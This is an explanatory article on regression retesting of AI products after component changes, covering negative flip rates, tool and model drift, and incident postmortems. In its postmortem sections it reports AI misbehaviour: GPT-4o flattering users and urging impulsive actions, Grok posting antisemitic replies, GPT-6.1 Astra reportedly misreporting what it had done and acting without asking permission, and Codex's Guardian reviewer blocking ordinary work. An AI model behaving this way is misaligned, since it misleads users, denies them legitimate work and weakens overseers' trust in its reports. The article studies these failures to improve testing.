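# Regression retesting of AI products after a component changes

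## What is regression retesting, and what counts as a change to an AI product?

Regression retesting means testing a product again after one of its parts has changed, to find out whether everything that worked before still works. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable before the change and is worse after it. The practice comes from ordinary software engineering and is somewhat harder to apply to products built on large language models (LLMs).

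The language model is one component of an AI product. The developer also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, and usually gives the model tools to call and documents to draw on. Ordinary code connects these parts. Many products add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Any of these components can change while the others stay the same.

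### An example product

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that a kettle arrived broken. A safeguard classifier screens the message. Code then searches a retrieval index, which stores the shop's policies and product pages, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. The input also includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and a description of the one available tool, which issues refunds. The model either writes a reply or outputs a request to run the refund tool with an order number and an amount. If it requests a refund, the code runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which writes its reply. The classifier screens that reply before the customer sees it.

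The shop tests the assistant on 500 scenarios. A scenario is one test case, consisting of an input, its starting conditions and a rule for judging the result. In one scenario, the test database contains a 31-day-old order, and the customer asks for a refund under a 30-day policy. The assistant passes if it issues no refund and mentions the time limit in its reply. A system-level test runs a scenario through the whole assembly, from the customer's message to the final reply or refund. A full retest runs all 500 scenarios again after a change.

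### What can change

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, list the levels at which an LLM-based system can change: the model, the prompts, the settings under which the model generates text, the surrounding code, external tools, and the filters on inputs and outputs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds the documents, and recommends rerunning the tests after a major update to them or a change in how retrieval ranks them. For the support assistant, the combined list looks like this:

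| Component | Changes the shop makes | Changes that come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Moves to a newer or cheaper model; alters a generation setting | The provider updates the model behind a fixed name, changes how it serves the model, or retires it |
| System prompt | Rewrites an instruction; adds an example | None in this product |
| Retrieval index | Adds a new returns policy; changes the ranking method | A manufacturer edits product pages that the index copies |
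| Refund tool | Adds an input field; changes a default | The payment company rewords the tool's description or alters what the tool does |
| Surrounding code | Changes how it shortens long conversations | A software library updates |
| Safeguard classifier | Installs a new version; moves the blocking threshold | The vendor retrains a classifier that it hosts |

Developers normally test a new version of a software library before choosing to adopt it. With a hosted model, however, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that the provider can change the model's weights, its safety policies or the systems that serve it while the product keeps sending requests to the same address.

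Sometimes the provider announces the change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a model name, "chat-latest", that points to a model currently in use in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved that name to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Google has similar "latest" names for its Gemini models, which it says get "hot-swapped" with every new release after two weeks' notice by email. Both companies steer production software towards more specific names, but the models behind those names can also change. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". On 25 September, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without changing the models' names, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

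Without an announcement, it is hard to know whether anything changed. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 coding prompts on several Claude models, and a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could explain the result just as well.

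Tools supplied by outside parties also change. Many products reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024, under which an outside party runs a server that offers tools. Each tool comes with a plain-language description that goes into the model's input, so it is in effect a part of the prompt that somebody else wrote. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the version histories of 515 MCP servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* and found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed another 22.1%. Rewording a tool's description was among the most common edits.

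The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026) lets a server notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but the public record of servers is less complete. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that the server's description or remote address changed but its identifiers did not. Many of these changes may be harmless, since the figure includes reworded descriptions. But it also misses changes to the tools themselves, because the registry holds no tool definitions.

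Monitoring tool descriptions is also not enough, because a tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two releases of DBHub, a database tool, with the same relevant description. The older release would modify a database in read-only mode, and the newer one blocked such changes. In GitHub's server, both the description and the behavior changed. A request to create a repository that gives only a name produces a public repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4.

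### Regression testing in ordinary software

Suppose the shop had no AI, only a function that calculates refunds. A programmer writes a test to check that the function gives 45.00 for a £45 order returned after ten days. An automated system reruns this test and all the others after every later change to the code. The same input should give the same output, so if the answer becomes 40.00, either the change broke something or the refund policy changed and the test is out of date. One failing test is reason enough to hold back a release. When programmers fix a bug, they usually add a test that would fail if the bug came back.

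Ma, Yang and Kästner, in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024), argued that language models break three assumptions behind regression testing: that there is a single notion of correctness, that rewording a prompt makes no difference, and that output is repeatable.

The refund function is either right or wrong, and one wrong answer means a bug, but a support reply can be right in many different wordings. Even where only one answer is right, an updated model tends to lose some cases it used to get right while gaining others, so a team that blocked every release with even one new failure would rarely release anything. Looking only at the overall score hides where the losses fall. Ma and colleagues propose testing slices, which are groups of related scenarios, and failing a slice only when its score changes by more than a set threshold. The support assistant might have one slice for refunds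 and another for late deliveries.

Rewording a prompt, unlike renaming a variable throughout a program, can change how the product behaves. Even moving an instruction from the start of a prompt to the end can change a model's answers, and the wording that works best on one model may not work best on the next. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a common problem in which a minor variation in the prompt changes the output format and breaks the code that reads it. A test result therefore applies only to a particular prompt on a particular model, and developers have to keep track of both.

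The same scenario can pass one test run and fail the next, even when nothing has changed, because models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but outputs can vary even at zero, and some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, no longer accept custom temperatures. One new failure after an update is therefore weak evidence of a regression, and it takes repeated runs to distinguish a regression from random variation.

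### The toxicity-detection study

Ma and colleagues based their argument on a case study of older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series from March 2022 to September 2023. The models labeled text as toxic or non-toxic. The test data were 1,000 public comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, 74 of them toxic. The researchers tried four prompts: a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed instruction, and a short instruction with two examples. The five models formed ten pairs of an older and a newer model, and the researchers treated each pair as a possible update.

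Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations, in most cases by more than five percentage points. The same update could help one task or prompt and hurt another. Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the public comments by about 12 points on average and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by about 17. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the public comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the prompt that included examples. A developer who used the plain name "gpt-3.5-turbo" would have received that update automatically.

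In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one answer went from right to wrong. For 63.8% of the regressions, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeat runs, so checking only the scenarios where a model's answers vary would have missed most of them. Toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the GitHub data but 90% of its regressions, which is good support for testing by slice.

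The exact percentages deserve less weight, because the study covered one narrow task and so many of the public comments were non-toxic that a program answering "non-toxic" every time would have scored 95.9%, better than any combination tested. But *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found a dependence on prompts in newer models. It tested six model families on grading how well search results match a query. For nearly all of them, changing the model made more previously correct grades wrong under a detailed rubric prompt than under a simpler one.

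### Negative flips

A negative flip is a scenario that the old version passed and the new version fails. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from an upgrade of Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old model correctly chose the blue whale, but the new one chose the howler monkey.

Suppose the shop replaces its model and looks at 100 of its scenarios. Before the change 80 passed, and now 84 do. Comparing them one by one gives:

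| | Passes now | Fails now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| **Failed before** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The assistant gained ten scenarios and lost six. The negative flip rate is the share of previously passed scenarios that now fail:

negative flip rate = (passed before and fails now) ÷ (passed before) = 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5%

The shop could not have learned this from the two totals alone. A rise from 80 to 84 could have involved no losses, or as many as 16 if all 20 of the old failures had started to pass, so the rate could have been anything from 0% to 20%.

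Papers differ on what to divide by. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an earlier paper on image classifiers, divides by all the cases, which here gives 6 ÷ 100, or 6%. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right, as in the formula above. Their rate suits retesting better because it measures how much of what worked has broken. Anyone comparing published rates needs to check which denominator each one uses.

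The negative flip rate counts a clumsy greeting and a wrongly issued refund equally. It also picks up noise. If every scenario had a 90% chance of passing on any given run, running an unchanged assistant twice would produce a negative flip rate of about 10%. Sheng and Lu avoided this by setting the temperature to zero, which a shop with a live product may be unable or unwilling to do.

### Why component tests are not enough

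Testing only the component that changed takes less work but can miss faults, because the tester supplies fixed inputs, while in the product those inputs come from the other components. Suppose a new version of the refund tool returns amounts in pence instead of pounds. The tool's tests pass because its programmers updated them at the same time, and the model's tests pass because they replay a tool result recorded last month. In the assembled assistant, a customer who is owed £45 is told that £4,500 is on its way.

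*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the toxicity study's) argues that many faults arise this way, as data passes between the model, the part that assembles the prompt, and the outer code. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) gives examples from tool servers whose code is valid by itself. A server may advertise an input format that doesn't match the function behind it, or write log messages into the channel that carries the protocol's messages.

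Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect. They had a language model edit the tools on 123 servers, aiming to preserve what the tools did, and tested whether the edited tools worked. Then they gave agents the same tasks as before. After five rounds of edits, GPT-5.4's average task-completion score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77. The edits were simulated and another language model did the scoring, so the sizes of these drops are rough estimates.

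One of their cases was a request for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The agent originally called the ticket tool directly, got all the trains between the two cities and earned full marks. The edited tool still worked, but the description of one input now mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes and searched only for trains between one station in each city, and its score dropped to 5.

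## How have small changes broken products that had passed their tests?

AI developers sometimes publish a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, after a change breaks a product. The more candid ones give dates and list the tests that the change passed. Postmortems are good evidence of how tests miss faults, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They cover only faults that somebody noticed and the developer chose to disclose, and there is no matching count of harmless changes or unnoticed regressions.

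### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a Claude model reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) attributes a long run of complaints to three changes to the software and instructions around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

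| Change | Live | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default setting |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | All |

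Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much they write. The default for Opus 4.6 was high, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic tested medium effort and found that it made the model slightly less intelligent but gave much shorter waits on most tasks, so it made medium the default.

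The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. It added startup notices and a selector to encourage people to raise the setting themselves. Most stayed on medium, so Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. The loss may have been concentrated in the hardest tasks, but Anthropic gives no breakdown.

**Deleted reasoning.** On every turn, Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation, including its earlier reasoning, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. To save money and time, Anthropic caches input it has already processed. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and Anthropic then has to process the whole conversation again at the next request. To make that request cheaper, Anthropic wanted Claude Code to drop the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, then go back to sending the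 full history.

Because of a bug, it also dropped the old reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive, with odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also stopped requests from matching the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

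The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers also made it harder to reproduce, and another change, to how the program displayed reasoning, hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Staff took more than a week to find the cause.

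People often leave sessions idle for an hour in real work, though this may be unusual in a test suite. devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports that the programmer Simon Willison had 11 sessions open when he read the postmortem, and that he does much of his prompting in stale ones. A test for this bug could simulate the idle hour by moving the clock forward. It would then need to send at least two messages, because the deletion on the first was intentional.

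Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so before releasing it, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, a method called ablation. If the score rises when a line is removed and nothing else changes, that line made the product worse. The engineers also used a broader set of evaluations than they had before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April.

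If that drop means three percentage points, the shop assistant would fail 15 more of its 500 scenarios, which could easily be mistaken for chance in a single run. Anthropic also says that the limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. Removing a line from the full prompt can reveal such an interaction, but testing the line by itself on an old prompt might not.

### Why it looked like general decline

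The effort change and the caching bug were both live for 12 days. None of the three faults was live from 10 April until the length limit took effect on 16 April. A user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing before 16 April. Another user might have had poor results in March, good results for a week, and then poor results for a few days. Because the complaints began on different dates and involved different types of session, together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

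Users did much of the investigating. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. InfoQ (2026) notes that the postmortem describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. Anthropic had earlier responded to complaints by saying that it had announced two changes in its public changelog, as Fortune (2026) reported, but a company can't list a bug there until it has found it.

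In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models made Claude's responses worse. InfoQ (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler bug. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*). A test that checks only whether the agent finished the task can therefore pass while the work gets slower and clumsier. Privacy controls also kept engineers from seeing most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

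After the 2026 incident, Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the exact public build. It also said it would run a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It would try out changes that might lower the quality of the model's work for longer, and release them gradually, starting with a small share of users.

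### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing people. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Others concerned memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

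Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new model behaved:

- Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users, generally looked good. They covered math, coding, chat and personality.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less happy. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, although the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more worried about tone and style.

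None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the new training signal rewarded. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, an overly agreeable model will do well in both training and the A/B test.

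OpenAI trusted favorable metrics over the hunches of a few testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for around five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then, according to OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

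OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. In September 2026 it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over such problems. The model had improved on laziness but had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before pushing ahead (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing a Wall Street Journal article).

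### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt to require a particular response on a political topic. Gizmodo reported that Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to innocuous questions.

The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt apparently had no tests to pass. xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company had reversed the edit by the time it explained the incident, late the next day. It had also blamed an incident that February on an unauthorized edit by a former OpenAI employee. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter review, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication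 of Grok's system prompts, The Decoder reported.

The July incident began with an ordinary update to software that prepares Grok's input. The update, which xAI made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, added a set of old instructions that the company had stopped using. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

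xAI's engineers ran ablations on the added instructions and identified three as the cause. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The other two look harmless: match the tone and context of the post, and reply like a human in a way that keeps people engaged. But on X the post might be part of a thread full of hate speech, and Grok matched that too. A tester who tried the same instructions on polite questions would probably have seen little wrong.

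xAI said that it normally tests a new language model separately and then again inside Grok, with the system prompt and tools in place. It didn't say whether it had run any of those tests on this code update. The underlying model hadn't changed, so a company that retests only when it changes the model would have had no reason to. Afterwards, xAI deleted the old instructions, rewrote the system and tested it on simulations of the posts and threads that had set Grok off.

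xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. PolitiFact noted that over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI made that change deliberately, only days before the change it blamed.

The incident then affected the next model through its search tool. Grok 4, released on 9 July, had no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, records that xAI fixed this by adding an instruction for Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. A test of the surname question could have passed before 8 July and failed a week later, with no change to the model, the prompt or the search tool's code, because the web, which is effectively a component of this product, had changed.

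### Codex, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also drew a wave of complaints after a new model, GPT-5-Codex, launched on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's main product measurements showed no immediate sign of a problem, but the company assigned a team of engineers to investigate. The resulting report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), describes several smaller causes rather than a single large one.

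One problem in Codex involved failed file edits. The model sometimes responded by deleting the file and creating it again, which risks losing the file if the process is interrupted between the two steps. Another problem was compaction, in which Codex has the model summarize a conversation that has grown too long and continue from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. A suite of short tasks would miss this decline because it would never trigger compaction.

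A separate bug in how Codex selected output text made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At that rate, a 500-scenario test suite would trigger the bug about once per run, and whoever saw the result might well dismiss it as a fluke.

OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers. It also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) to leave fewer possible versions of the product to investigate.

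The team also evaluated every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and found no loss of performance, but they missed a fault in version 0.43, released on 1 October. A security change had removed settings that specify where to find shared code libraries, so tools that Codex started could load the wrong library and run very slowly, usually without a clear error message. Fitch, a Codex user whose *Ghost in the Codex Machine* gives these dates, reported the cause to OpenAI, with benchmarks, on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

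The fault had been in the product for 100 days, and without one persistent user it might not be on record. A dedicated team spent a week of that time searching for this kind of problem but missed it, probably because evaluations on machines that didn't depend on those settings would have looked normal.

The next documented failure came from Guardian, a safeguard in Codex that uses a language model with its own prompt to check the agent's proposed actions. Version 0.144.0, released on 9 July 2026, changed Guardian's prompt, and Guardian began treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI restored the old prompt four days later. OpenAI's release note gave little detail beyond the phrase "prompting regression", so there is no public record of what tests the new prompt had passed.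 Vaughan says the change was meant to catch more dangerous actions. If the tests consisted mostly of dangerous actions, a reviewer that blocked too much would have scored very well.

### Why the tests missed the faults

The table compares the causes. Some incidents appear more than once, and the judgments in the last column were made in hindsight.

| Cause | Incidents | What might have caught it |
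|---|---|---|
| No test for the affected behavior | GPT-4o's sycophancy; Claude Code's length limit | A sycophancy evaluation; a broader set of coding tasks |
| Test setup unlike the public one | Claude Code's deleted reasoning; probably Codex's missing library settings | Testing the public build on machines set up as users' are |
| A state the tests never reached | Claude Code's deleted reasoning; Codex after several compactions | Scenarios with long sessions and idle periods |
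| Interaction between changes | GPT-4o's training changes; the length limit and other prompt edits | Testing the final combination, then removing changes one at a time |
| A warning overruled | GPT-4o's expert testers; the lower scores at medium effort | A rule, agreed beforehand, about which results block a release |
| Review bypassed | Grok in May 2025 | Access controls that stop anyone from changing the prompt alone |

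Running the old suite more times would have done little to catch most of these failures. Repetition helps when a scenario fails only some of the time, as with Codex's language switching, but not when no scenario covers the behavior or the suite never creates the conditions for the fault. For example, a suite of short sessions would not have triggered Anthropic's caching bug, however many times Anthropic ran it.

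The overruled warnings are a different kind of failure, because the decision-makers already had the information. Better tests might have made the GPT-4o warning more convincing, but someone would still have had to decide how much weight to give an expert's vague objection against a good A/B result. It isn't obvious that testers should always overrule a good A/B result, since experts also dislike some changes that turn out to be fine, and companies don't write postmortems about those.

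Interactions between changes are the hardest to test thoroughly. Ten pending changes, each included or left out, make 1,024 possible combinations. Developers can realistically test only the combination they plan to ship, then remove changes from it to find the cause if something looks wrong. OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o with all its changes combined but had no test for sycophancy.

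## How much does behaviour shift when the model is replaced?

Replacing the model can affect every reply a product writes and every tool call it makes. Developers do it to get better or cheaper results, or because the provider is about to switch off the old model. They usually have the new model's benchmark scores, but these are averages. In the toxicity-detection study, most updates that raised the average also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Newer models now provide better evidence.

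### Three GPT upgrades

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This covers three upgrades, because a customer can move up one version at a time or go straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Xu and Wu asked each model 900 public benchmark questions, 50 times each, and collected 135,000 responses. The questions came from SuperGPQA (500 on graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH (100 hard olympiad mathematics problems) and IFBench (300 that test whether a model follows precise instructions). Only the model's name changed between runs.

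Each question was classified by how its pass rate changed from the old model to the new one. A question had reliably regressed if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a significance test, adjusted for the number of questions, showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. Improvements followed the same rule in reverse. A question was practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 20 points either way, and all other questions were inconclusive. With 50 runs per model, a question that drops from 45 passes to 25 has reliably regressed, one that drops from 49 to 47 is practically equivalent, and one that drops from 30 to 23 is inconclusive.

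To check that this rule doesn't classify random variation as change, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 results for each question and shuffled the labels, so that a random 50 counted as the old model's and the rest as the new model's. They reran the classification on 1,000 such shuffles for each upgrade and benchmark. Shuffling removes any real difference between the two groups, and the rule detected none in at least 95% of the shuffles.

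Xu and Wu tested the models one after another over two weeks, so the check can't distinguish a difference between models from a temporary fault in OpenAI's servers during one model's turn.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
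| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Results on most questions were practically equivalent before and after the replacement, but in every row some questions reliably improved and others reliably regressed. The average rose in six of the nine rows, yet between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions in each of those rows reliably regressed, which a team looking only at averages would have missed.

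Whether Sol counts as a regression also depends on the model it replaces. On the mathematics problems, Sol scored 4.1 points below GPT-5.5 but 3.2 points above GPT-5.4.

To see what a team would find with one run per question, Xu and Wu also picked one of the 50 runs at random for each question and model. They found 175 apparent negative flips across the nine rows. Of these, 87 were reliable regressions, and eight were on questions where the new model was reliably better. The single runs missed the other 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

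The percentages in the table are not estimates for a typical product. Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks and chose ones with many uncertain questions, which a model passes on some runs and fails on others. They rejected better-known benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, because these had too few uncertain questions. A support assistant that handles mostly routine requests probably has fewer uncertain scenarios, so a smaller share of its scenarios might regress. But each benchmark question took a single model call, with no tools or earlier conversation, and a product that makes several calls in a row has more chances to go wrong.

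### Formatting and length

IFBench's checker computes a strict score on each response exactly as the model wrote it, and a loose score that allows small differences in surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so nearly all of the loss was in exact formatting.

How much this matters depends on whether code or a person reads the output. In the shop's assistant, ordinary code reads the model's refund requests, and an extra line of text around a request could stop the refund from going through. A customer might not notice the same flaw in a reply, so it makes sense for the shop to score refund requests more strictly than replies.

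A new model may also write more, which raises costs because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). On IFBench, the median request used 13% more tokens with Sol than with GPT-5.5, but at the 95th percentile the increase was 68%. Averages and medians can hide such large increases. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said publicly that the team had focused on average and median usage before launching Sol and missed cases where usage was much higher.

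### Other model families

Xu and Wu built on Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of much smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. To classify the changes, Cacioli used an index that clinical psychologists use to help judge whether a patient's questionnaire score has changed by more than the measurement error.

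Average scores rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Yet Llama did reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions and Qwen on 12.7%, while both improved on slightly more. Llama's scores fell in physics and Qwen's in law. The questions where results changed in one family were almost unrelated to those in the other, so a list of regressions from one upgrade is probably little help in planning for a different one.

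Some of these figures are questionable. The paper gives two incompatible counts of changed questions for Llama, 426 and 591. Its shuffling check is also weaker than Xu and Wu's. For Qwen, shuffled labels could produce 299 apparent losses, more than the 254 that Cacioli observed, probably because the shuffle moved each question's ten answers together, so a large change stayed large and only its direction was random. The basic finding for Qwen still looks sound, because half of the changed questions moved by 90 percentage points or more, for example from nine right answers in ten to none, and chance is very unlikely to cause changes that large in so many questions.

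Some updates change far more than others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, the study of models that grade search results, found that moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong, while moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini turned 28.0% from right to wrong. These appear to be shares of all grades. GPT-4o mini had only about 58% of grades right, so the update would have made nearly half of its correct grades wrong.

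Going back to an older model can be worse than upgrading. In the same study, upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of grades, but going back broke 21.8%. A company that switches to an older model to save money also needs to retest.

### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Suppose the shop's old model always told customers how long a refund would take, although the system prompt didn't include an instruction to do so. Customers came to rely on this information. The new model follows every written instruction but leaves it out.

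Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how often this happens. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared in some prompts but not others. Scripts and LLM judges checked the outputs against all 20. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

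When a prompt left out a requirement, the share of outputs that met it fell by more than 20% after a model update in 5.9% of cases. Drops this large were almost twice as common as for stated requirements. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

Models often do what developers want without being told. In a related test, they met 41.1% of the unstated requirements at least 98% of the time. These behaviours come from training, and the next model's training may produce different ones. A team might not have noticed that it depended on them, and so have no scenario that tests them.

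Writing every requirement into the prompt is only a partial solution. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, and performance fell by up to 19%. The drop may be smaller for current models, which are generally better at following long instructions. It seems safer to state only the requirements that the model doesn't already meet, but to keep scenarios for every requirement. Before an upgrade, the shop could read a sample of the old model's replies and list the useful things the model did that nobody had asked for.

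### Training the new model to keep old behavior

Researchers have also tried to prevent negative flips while training the new model. Early methods, mostly for classifiers, trained the new model to imitate the old one (distillation), combined several models' answers (an ensemble) or blended the old model's weights with the new one's. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models that write text.

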